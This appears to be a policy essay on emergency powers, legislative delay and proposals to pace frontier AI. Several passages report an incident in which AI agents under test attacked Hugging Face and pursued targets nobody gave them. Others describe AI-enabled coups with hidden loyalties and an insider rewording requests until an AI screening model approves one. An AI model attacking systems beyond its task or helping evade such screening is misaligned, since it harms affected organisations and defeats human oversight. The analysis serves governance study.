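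The European Parliament has to vote on each request for urgency. On 1 April 2025 it agreed to fast-track a bill postponing companies' duties to report on their environmental and social effects, and two days later it passed the bill by 531 votes to 69 without the usual committee report. The bill was urgent because companies were about to spend money on reports that the EU planned to simplify, not because of a disaster.

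### Why emergencies seldom end

A US president can use more than 130 special powers by declaring a national emergency, according to *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act* by the watchdog group POGO. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency expires after a year, but the president can renew it alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act by February 2026, and that more than half were still in effect. The oldest, about Iran, dates from the Carter administration.

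Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by simple majorities in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) argues that this destroyed a bargain under which presidents received broad powers that Congress could take back. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so a president with 34 loyal senators can keep an emergency going indefinitely.

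The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency up to February 2025. Only one became law. President Biden signed it in 2023, ending the Covid emergency about a month before he had planned to. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions, and attempts to override him failed in both chambers.

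The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but in practice Congress has treated this review as optional. A Senate committee held such a review twice in 1980 for the Iran emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing an end to an ongoing emergency from then until a member introduced a resolution in 2005–06.

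Once a member introduces a resolution to end a national emergency, a committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and the chamber should vote within three more. These deadlines have no enforcement mechanism. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. This kept the 15 days from running out, so House leaders didn't have to allow a vote.

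Two bills would reverse the default, so that an emergency would end if Congress did nothing. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would end an emergency after 20 days of sittings unless Congress approved it by law, and the *Article One Act* (2026) would require Congress to approve each renewal. But a president who wants to keep the present rule can veto either bill.

### The 2025 emergency tariffs

Trump's tariffs show how long it can take to check and undo a fast use of emergency powers. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to tax imports.

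| Date | Event | Days since the first tariff order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China ordered | 0 |
| 2 April 2025 | tariffs of at least 10 per cent on almost all countries ordered | 60 |
| 9 April 2025 | the total rate on most Chinese goods raised to 145 per cent | 67 |
| 28 May 2025 | a trade court rules against the tariffs, which continue during the appeal | 116 |
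| 29 August 2025 | an appeals court agrees | 209 |
| 20 February 2026 | the Supreme Court agrees | 384 |
| 20 April 2026 | the customs agency opens its refund system | 443 |
| 31 July 2026 | refunds reach about $100 billion | 545 |

Trump raised the tariff rate on Chinese goods twice in two days in April 2025. The courts took more than a year to reach a final ruling, even though the Supreme Court expedited the case.

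In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority could find no statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. Three of the six added that Congress must clearly authorise a power this large, even in an emergency statute. The majority did not decide whether long-standing trade deficits were the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that the law requires, so the ruling leaves presidents largely free to judge for themselves what an emergency is.

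The government estimated that it owed about $166 billion to more than 330,000 importers. By 26 October 2026 the customs agency had validated claims for nearly $138 billion, though validation does not mean payment, according to the National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. As of mid-October, suing was the only confirmed way for importers to recover older payments that had become final, according to Braumiller Law Group's *CAPE Phase 3 Set For October 6 After Data-Validation Delay* (2026). On 8 October, a judge allowed importers who had not sued to proceed as a group, according to the National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings*. The government is appealing against the wider refund order.

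Even full repayment would go to importers, and shoppers who paid higher prices have no claim on the customs agency. The ruling also did not end the policy. According to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*, Trump replaced the tariffs with a worldwide 10 per cent tariff under a trade law that allows it for only 150 days. The trade court ruled against this tariff too in May, but the appeals court let it continue during the appeal. It expired in July, before the courts had finished reviewing it, and the administration then imposed new tariffs on 60 economies under another law.

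### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy in these countries was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This doesn't prove that the emergencies caused the erosion. A coup attempt or an insurgency can both weaken a democracy and give its government a reason to declare an emergency, and a leader who already plans to dismantle checks on their power may declare one as a first step.

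In a 2022 article, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency advantages. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. The result on deaths surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possible explanation is that poor or badly run countries tend to have such constitutions, so the finding is a better reason not to assume that emergency powers save lives than to conclude that they cause deaths.

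### Whether speed should favour the executive

The political theorist William Scheuerman argued in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that a faster society shifts power to the executive, which he saw as a danger to democracy. In the classic division of powers, legislators debate general rules for the future, judges settle past disputes, and the executive handles present events. As business and technology speed up, statutes go out of date sooner and more decisions seem too urgent for long debate, so legislators hand those decisions to officials. Each transfer may be sensible, but together they leave the legislature with much less to decide.

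The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, because it can act faster, keep secrets and learn more. They accepted that governments make mistakes under pressure, but saw no reason to think that these are worse than mistakes in normal times, or that judges would do better. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011) they added that legal limits hardly restrain a modern president, but elections and public opinion do.

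The tariffs offer some support for that last claim. On 9 April 2025, a week after announcing the worldwide tariffs, Trump paused the higher rates for most countries for 90 days, after share and bond prices had fallen sharply. Market pressure brought this partial retreat much sooner than the Supreme Court's ruling, which came 324 days after the announcement. But investors could see the harm daily, whereas the public couldn't object to the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records because it didn't know about it.

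AI could make Scheuerman's worry more serious, since a president can tell officials to use it at once, while legislators still have to agree on how to act on its analysis. It also weakens one of Posner and Vermeule's arguments. If software can summarise a crisis for a legislator or a judge within an hour, the executive's information advantage shrinks to whatever it keeps secret.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

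In a 2004 article, *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed emergency powers that become harder to extend over time. The president could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet and vote. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months, and each further two-month renewal would need a larger majority.

| Period | Approval needed | Senators who could end the emergency, if all 100 vote |
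|---|---|---|
| First week or two | none | none |
| Next two months | simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 per cent | 21 |

Under the National Emergencies Act, the president and 34 senators can keep an emergency in force even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it, whereas Ackerman's plan would let 21 senators end one after about six and a half months. This would give the opposition a real say in whether an emergency became permanent, even if the president's party controlled the legislature. But 21 senators could also use a real emergency to demand something unrelated, much as Texas's lieutenant governor used the medical board.

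Requiring rising majorities would not have stopped every long emergency. The Commons renewed the Coronavirus Act by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, both over 80 per cent of those voting. The votes in favour came from only 51 and 74 per cent of all 650 members, however, so a rule that counted absent members as opponents would have ended the powers.

South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to extend over time. It lasts 21 days at first, the National Assembly can extend it by a majority for up to three months, and any later extension needs 60 per cent. When Covid arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it every month. The state of disaster lasted just over two years without any of those votes. A strict renewal rule works only if governments can't get similar powers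 under a law with looser renewal rules.

Ackerman's plan also does little about the first two weeks. He had terrorist attacks in mind, after which a president might order arrests and close airports. Officials using AI could draft hundreds of orders in that time and put many of them into effect before the first vote. A wait of days is also little protection if the act that follows can't be undone, as when someone used a loan lasting seconds to win Beanstalk's emergency vote and empty its funds. A legislature could reduce the risk by allowing only reversible acts before it votes. It might require the government to hold the revenue from any emergency tariff in a separate account until legislators approve the tariff, so that nobody has to wait 443 days for a refund system to open.

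## How actors with fast AI could get round delay

An official can skip a wait openly by claiming an emergency, and a court may later examine the claim. Actors with fast AI can get round delay in six other ways. They can shorten the work, win over the people who must agree, act before anyone has decided, act where nobody has to approve, send reviewers more than they can examine, or replace the officials who could refuse.

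### Shortening the work

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI would help write its laws. The cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run a system that links federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, follows legal changes abroad, and regularly suggests amendments. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system will speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent by reducing the time and effort needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment.

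If that figure means lawmaking will take 70 per cent less time, a law that used to need 100 days will need 30. If it means officials will get through 70 per cent more work a day, the law will need 59. Either way, the saving comes out of work time, and it is still only a target. In November 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said the government was still developing the system and hoped to open it to public bodies, lawmakers and legal specialists in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Nobody could yet check the 70 per cent against a finished system, nineteen months after the announcement.

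The UAE suits this route because few people there can block a law. Its Federal National Council can debate federal bills and suggest changes, but it can't stop them. Experts cited in Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* think this centralised model lets the country adopt new technology quickly, while legal scholars warn that AI may misinterpret legal texts. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* notes that other countries already use AI to write legislation. A parliament with two chambers and fixed reading days would save less time with the same software, just as fixed waits limit how much time US agencies save by drafting rules with AI.

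The main check on the UAE's plan is human review of the drafts. Al Hammadi said that specialists would do this, and a government white paper describes humans as the decision-makers at every critical point, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Checking each draft thoroughly would use up some of the time saved. But the cabinet is speeding up the later stages too. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* announced 32 AI advisers that assess proposals before ministers do and make recommendations, and a system that uses AI agents to help issue cabinet decisions. Ministers may soon receive AI assessments of drafts that AI also wrote.

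### Winning over the people who must agree

AI could shorten the time it takes to reach agreement by persuading the people who are holding out. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants.

Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of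 them trained for another eight hours against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

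In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write quickly. Its average message was 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They changed length and pace together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, and conversations with more claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

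A legislator differs from these participants in important ways. The participants were paid volunteers, while a legislator can close the window after one message. They also lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas a legislator may have to explain the change to a party leader, to voters and to advisers who will argue back. The persuaders in the study were strangers, but lobbyists have often known a legislator for years. AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. In a real dispute both sides can use AI, which the experiments did not test.

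Even so, a small effect can decide a close vote. In the September 2026 vote on assisted dying, nine MPs changing sides would have reversed the result. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people, depending on the group. An actor might achieve more by having the AI talk to a legislator's constituents, who are easier to reach and have fewer advisers.

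A long delay is the best protection against this route. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Most of a campaign's effect could therefore fade between the two votes on a Swedish constitutional amendment, if the campaign stopped after the first vote. California's 72-hour delay would probably be too short for that. Nobody knows how quickly the effect faded within those months, or whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

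### Acting first

An actor can also avoid all three sources of delay by presenting the body entitled to decide with a fait accompli, an act already carried out that is hard to undo. The US government did this in 2025 when it dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of the country's foreign aid. Staff protested outside its headquarters on 3 February, after Elon Musk posted that he and President Trump would shut it down, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama-appointed judge rules USAID shutdown likely unlawful*.

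| Date | Event | Days since 3 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | staff protest against the planned shutdown | 0 |
| 27 February 2025 | dismissed staff collect their belongings from headquarters | 24 |
| 18 March 2025 | a judge rules that the shutdown probably violates the Constitution | 43 |
| 28 March 2025 | an appeals court lets the shutdown continue during the appeal | 53 |
| 1 July 2025 | the State Department takes over what remains | 148 |
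| 29 September 2026 | 15 claims are still alive in a separate lawsuit over cancelled aid | 603 |

By the time of the first ruling, officials had closed USAID's headquarters, laid off most of its staff and ended most of its contracts, according to *Judge Blocks DOGE Dismantling of USAID* (Stieber, 2025). They argued that the president's power over foreign affairs covered all this. Judge Theodore Chuang disagreed because Congress had created the agency and had the authority to decide "whether, when and how" to close it, as quoted by the government workers' union AFGE. He blocked further cuts and ordered the government to restore staff access to email and payment systems. He also ordered it to preserve the headquarters in case a final ruling restored the agency (The Washington Times, 2025). Ten days later, the appeals court's decision removed that protection too.

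The government needed control of the building, the computers and the payments, and enough staff who would carry out its orders, but it didn't need AI for any of these steps. AI could speed this up by reading thousands of contracts and writing the termination letters in a day or two, so that the act is complete before a judge has read the first complaint. A court can still act in time if it issues a temporary order within hours, or if someone outside the actor's control has to release the money or the keys.

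Acting first also works less well when courts can void the action and Congress keeps funding the targeted agency. In March 2025 Trump set out to close the agency that runs Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Kari Lake, his pick to run the broadcaster, put its whole workforce on leave. A year later Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that she had run the parent agency unlawfully for part of 2025 and voided her actions in that role, including mass layoffs. *Judge says Kari Lake unlawfully ran USAGM, voids Voice of America layoffs* (Stelter, 2026) reports that Congress had meanwhile given the agency half a billion dollars more than she requested.

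The ruling came 219 days after Lake became acting CEO on 31 July 2025, and she said she would appeal. CBS News, in *Judge voids Kari Lake's actions as acting CEO of U.S. media agency*, reported that Voice of America was by then broadcasting in a handful of languages, compared with 49 in 2024. A judge can cancel a layoff and a legislature can fund a payroll, but neither can order listeners to come back. The same is true for a clinic abroad that lost its funding in February 2025.

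### Acting where nobody has to approve

A private company can often act without anyone's permission. US law does not generally require a developer to get government approval before training an AI model, so the company has no delay to get round. Delay helps the company here, because it slows only those who want to restrict the company. The company still needs chips, electricity, money and customers, and building a data centre takes far longer than writing a program.

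A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how late outsiders can learn about such an actor. OpenAI was testing its agents at the time. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 incident report and Fortune's coverage in August and September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
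| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |

The attack ended three days before the public heard of it and a week before OpenAI worked out who had carried it out. Breaking into a company's computers was already illegal, but a prohibition is enforced after someone breaks it, whereas a gatekeeper acts beforehand. No legislature, court or regulator had a decision to make before 11 July, so none could have slowed the attack. Only limits on what the agents could access would have stopped it in time.

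The episode is weak evidence about companies' deliberate decisions, since OpenAI did not choose to attack anyone, but it is better evidence about speed. If a group of agents can finish in three days something that takes a week to trace, a body that waits to start its review until it knows whom to question will start after the agents have finished.

### Sending more than reviewers can examine

A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each proposal if ten arrive that week, 24 minutes if 100 arrive, and 2.4 minutes if 1,000 arrive. The reviewer can still sign or refuse every one, but at that pace has no time to find the reasons a refusal requires. Fixed waiting periods don't help, because they can run at the same time for all the proposals.

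*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) finds precedents for this problem in imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to take all executive power himself. No emperor could deal with that much paperwork, so secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved it in red ink. In practice the secretaries' drafts became the decisions. In an earlier dynasty, emperors had let palace eunuchs carry urgent military messages, and the eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports reached the throne first. Niu thinks AI systems that select documents and write drafts put modern officials in a similar position, since approving a fluent draft is much easier than rebuilding the record behind it.

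The clearest modern case in the paper involved fairly simple software. The Dutch tax authority used a program to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, partly by treating dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officers could in theory review each file, but families marked as high-risk had almost no way to overcome the suspicion. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice.

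Niu's statistical evidence is much weaker. It covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu compares how far each government had moved its services online with whether a public database recorded any AI failure in that country. As services moved online, a recorded failure became less likely. One version of the estimate misses the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the version that meets it uses only six countries. Niu accepts that the same pattern would appear whether governments were preventing failures or hiding them.

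A wait protects a reviewer better if the reviewer has to do something during it. For high-stakes decisions, Niu suggests a compulsory pause in which the official must ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason before approving. Private firms would probably avoid such pauses because rivals would work faster without them, so Niu expects them to come mostly from regulation and public purchasing rules. The default also matters. A flood of submissions helps the actor when an act goes ahead unless somebody objects, as a US merger does after 30 days, but it produces a queue when each act needs approval after a real examination.

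### Replacing the officials who could refuse

Leaders would have less reason to follow a slow procedure if they did not need the cooperation of people who might refuse invalid orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without their help. Until now, this has required the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse or warn others. Davidson and his colleagues see three main dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to an institution's leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

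Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, imagines a president who wants a regulator to go after political opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, the president must persuade many officers to bend the rules in the same way, and any of them may object or talk to a reporter. If a language model does the agency's reviews instead, the president's appointees can have it process large numbers of cases and write plausible justifications. They can also revise a request until the model approves it.

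Suppose the model that screens requests wrongly approves 2 per cent of improper ones, and each rewording has an independent chance of approval. An insider who submits 100 versions then has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. A human officer would become suspicious well before the hundredth version. Real attempts would not be independent, so the chance may be lower, but an insider who learns from each refusal could also need fewer attempts.

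Peterson concludes from a mathematical model that clear rules and detailed records help overseers catch open violations, but that once those are rare, the next government can learn from the same rules and records exactly what will pass. He does not reject such safeguards, but recommends judging them partly by what a hostile successor could learn from them. His example is invented, and Davidson and his colleagues describe a risk that has not yet occurred. The mass dismissals at USAID show that a government can already remove people who might object, though it then has fewer people to do the work, a drawback AI could remove.

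Some governments are handing such work to AI for ordinary reasons. Al Hammadi said the UAE aims to shift half of its government work towards AI agents within two years, and gave the example of an agent that processes and issues trade licences. According to Al Bayan, she added that applicants must be able to learn who is responsible and to challenge a wrong or biased decision. Such an appeal is useful only if it reaches someone who can overrule the agent and whom the government can't easily dismiss. The strongest obstacle to this route is therefore a person who must consent to the few acts that matter most, such as paying out money or making an arrest. Software that refuses unlawful orders would also help, provided the leader can't simply replace it.

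### The case that institutions will set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. A new method may appear quickly, but organisations have to redesign their work around it, and physical experiments and construction take time. On this view, AI speeds up a few steps, but the remaining steps limit the pace of the whole process. The UAE's experience so far fits, since its government has taken more than a year and a half just to prepare a tool for writing laws faster.

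Most actors also need courts, banks and officials to treat their acts as valid. Lake could send layoff notices, but she couldn't make a court accept them. Companies need this recognition too when they sign contracts or borrow money, so even a company that can act quickly usually has good reason to wait for the registrar.

This case is strong when an actor wants to build something that others must accept for years, such as a tax, a merger or a new agency, but weaker when the actor only wants to stop something. Officials shut most of USAID within about six weeks because cancelling a contract, unlike signing one, doesn't need the other side's agreement. Slow adoption across the economy doesn't restrain such an actor much either, since only the actor's own office has to adopt the tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also didn't need a bank, court or official to treat the attack as valid.

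Whether a device still works depends on the device and on the route the actor takes around it. In the table below, a device holds if it still delays or stops the act, weakens if it does so only in part or some of the time, and fails if the actor can ignore it. The last column assumes that software already does most of the officials' work.

| Device | Shorten the work | Win people over | Act first | Act where nobody approves | Swamp reviewers | Replace officials |
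|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chambers | Holds: drafts don't create agreement | Weakens: a few changed votes can end a disagreement | Fails: the act comes before any vote | Fails: it slows only the law that would restrict the actor | Weakens: the second chamber has less time per bill | Weakens: legislators may still control the money |
| Readings and publication waits | Holds: the days must still pass | Weakens: persuaded members can often waive the wait | Fails: there is no bill to read | Fails: no bill is needed | Weakens: many bills can share the same days | Fails: orders need no reading |
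| 60-vote rule in the US Senate | Holds: the missing votes stay missing | Weakens: a campaign can target a few senators | Fails: a law to reverse the act also needs 60 votes | Fails: it protects the actor from new laws | Holds: limited floor time restricts the number of bills | Fails: a minority can't block an order |
| Constitutional amendment with an election between votes | Holds: faster drafting doesn't move the election | Holds: much of the effect can fade before the second vote | Weakens: courts may void the act, but late | Fails: constitutions mostly bind the state | Weakens: one package can contain many changes | Weakens: the text survives, but fewer people enforce it |
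| Notice and comment | Weakens: most of its delay is work | Holds: the agency must still give good reasons | Weakens: a court can strike the rule down later | Fails: it slows the regulator instead | Weakens: few groups can follow every proposal | Fails: software may apply an invalid rule |
| Sunset clause | Weakens: AI can write renewals without a real review | Weakens: a renewal may need only a few changed votes | Fails: expiry doesn't undo the act | Fails: the actor uses no temporary power | Fails: staff renew rules, or let them lapse, in bulk | Fails: software may keep using an expired power |
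| Standstill period | Holds: the clock runs at the same speed | Weakens: the actor may talk reviewers out of objecting | Weakens: only a technical lock prevents the act itself | Weakens: it covers only acts that a law lists, such as mergers | Fails: the wait ends even if nobody has read the plan | Weakens: it works if an outsider holds the lock |

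## Proposals for pacing AI decisions

Most of the older devices for slowing decisions fail against an actor who goes ahead before anyone has decided or who needs nobody's permission. Some proposals would slow such actors down, and others would speed up the institutions that check them. Still others would keep certain delays and use AI to get more out of the waiting time.

### Slowing the fast actors

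The best-known proposal for a slowdown comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. His own company would have to slow down under the proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had given them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

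He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He believes that with today's models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Like the reservoir study, his argument supports waiting only if somebody learns something useful in the meantime.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step, the only one it could take alone.

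His title echoes an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and many readers asked how pacing differs from pausing. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes an answer from Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety. Eth compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Another commenter said they had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

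On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. One would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could lengthen.

Such a wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes them 2.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one makes them 3 times as fast. In a 60-day wait they do 150 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. Making up the missing 30 would take ten days with the new model, so the wait delays them by ten days. These delays add up with each new model.

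Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that such a period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by a total of 126 days. That is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped for one or two years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same model, built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so neither confirms the other.

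Lifland supports the wait but thinks safety research needs many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. A few months' wait by American companies alone would cover a useful part of that work if it takes a year or two, but would make little difference if it takes a decade, unless China waited too.

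Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence by law, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Others doubt that AI companies are sincere about slowing down. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for doing so in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

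### Speeding up the institutions

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. One remedy is to make the institutions quicker.

In their 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argued that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade. At that pace, a bill that took two years to pass would become law after as much change as people used to see in twenty. Delay normally protects the status quo, but here the status quo would change during the delay, without a vote.

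Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that technology fails to match what people care about partly because voters and regulators take years or decades to respond. They want AI systems to hold a structured record of what people value and why. If a town had already decided that quiet nights matter more than cheap deliveries, an AI system could work out rules for delivery drones from that decision within a day, without the council reopening the debate. Edelman and colleagues concede that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

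A record of someone's values may not predict their decision on a new case, because people often find out what they think by arguing about it. Janet Daby, the MP, regretted her vote for assisted dying, and a record of her values made on the day of that vote would have predicted the wrong choice the next time. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on AI and public debate, call deliberation "inherently slow" because understanding other people and revising one's own beliefs takes time. They think a faster process would lose the change of mind that makes deliberation worth having.

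Faster institutions would also need people who can run the software. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) finds that public bodies lack the staff, purchasing rules and audit capacity to govern such tools, so they depend on vendors. Weinberg gives the example of an office that rushes 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours to meet a deadline. The office gets a tidy report but skips the careful review that helps people understand one another.

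### Keeping chosen delays

Defenders of slow institutions don't have to defend every delay. Gao argues in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, a companion piece to the interview, that selective friction restrains radical governments and makes people deliberate, while other friction only shuts people out. Language barriers are an example of the second kind. The European Union works in 24 official languages, and machine translation lets more citizens follow its debates without shortening them.

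Enríquez and colleagues similarly argue that AI should make information easier to get and leave deliberation to people. For a 60-day comment period, this means keeping all 60 days but reducing the work of understanding a proposal. A commuters' group could then understand it on the first day and spend the other 59 finding allies. Weinberg warns, though, that software may merge a small group's concerns into a general category or omit them.

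This position best fits the record of the older devices. It keeps the fixed waits, which still work, and strengthens the reviewers, who are usually the weak point. But it does nothing about actors who never enter the procedure. A company that can train a model without asking anyone must be made subject to a waiting period before anyone can use that time well.

### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

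So far, the only actors who have slowed the development of the most capable AI models are the companies that build them.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | drops its pledge to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate |
| August | OpenAI | pauses some training for two weeks, then resumes |
| September | OpenAI | pauses training and testing of its most capable models, and shelves a release planned for October |
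| November | Anthropic | delays the first stage of training its next model, and adopts a 14-day wait |

Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Axios reported OpenAI's August pause, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's newest step, a 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps to improve later ones. The company may lengthen the wait over time.

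Outsiders can verify very little of this. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The 14-day wait exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which work is exempt and which is forbidden. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares.

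The post concedes that a delay probably occurred, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed one of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Pauses also cost money. Amodei wrote in October that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI spoke of a "real competitive cost" to its September pause. A company that expects to bear that loss alone has a reason to keep its pauses short.

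OpenAI therefore wants common standards. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

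This differs from Amodei's wait because it ends when somebody judges the safeguards adequate, which could take a day or ten years. Lifland thinks any such judgement would be disputed for now. A fixed date is cruder, but the parties can't argue about whether it has arrived.

### What the law requires

The binding laws mostly require companies to report what they do, and hardly ever to wait before doing it.

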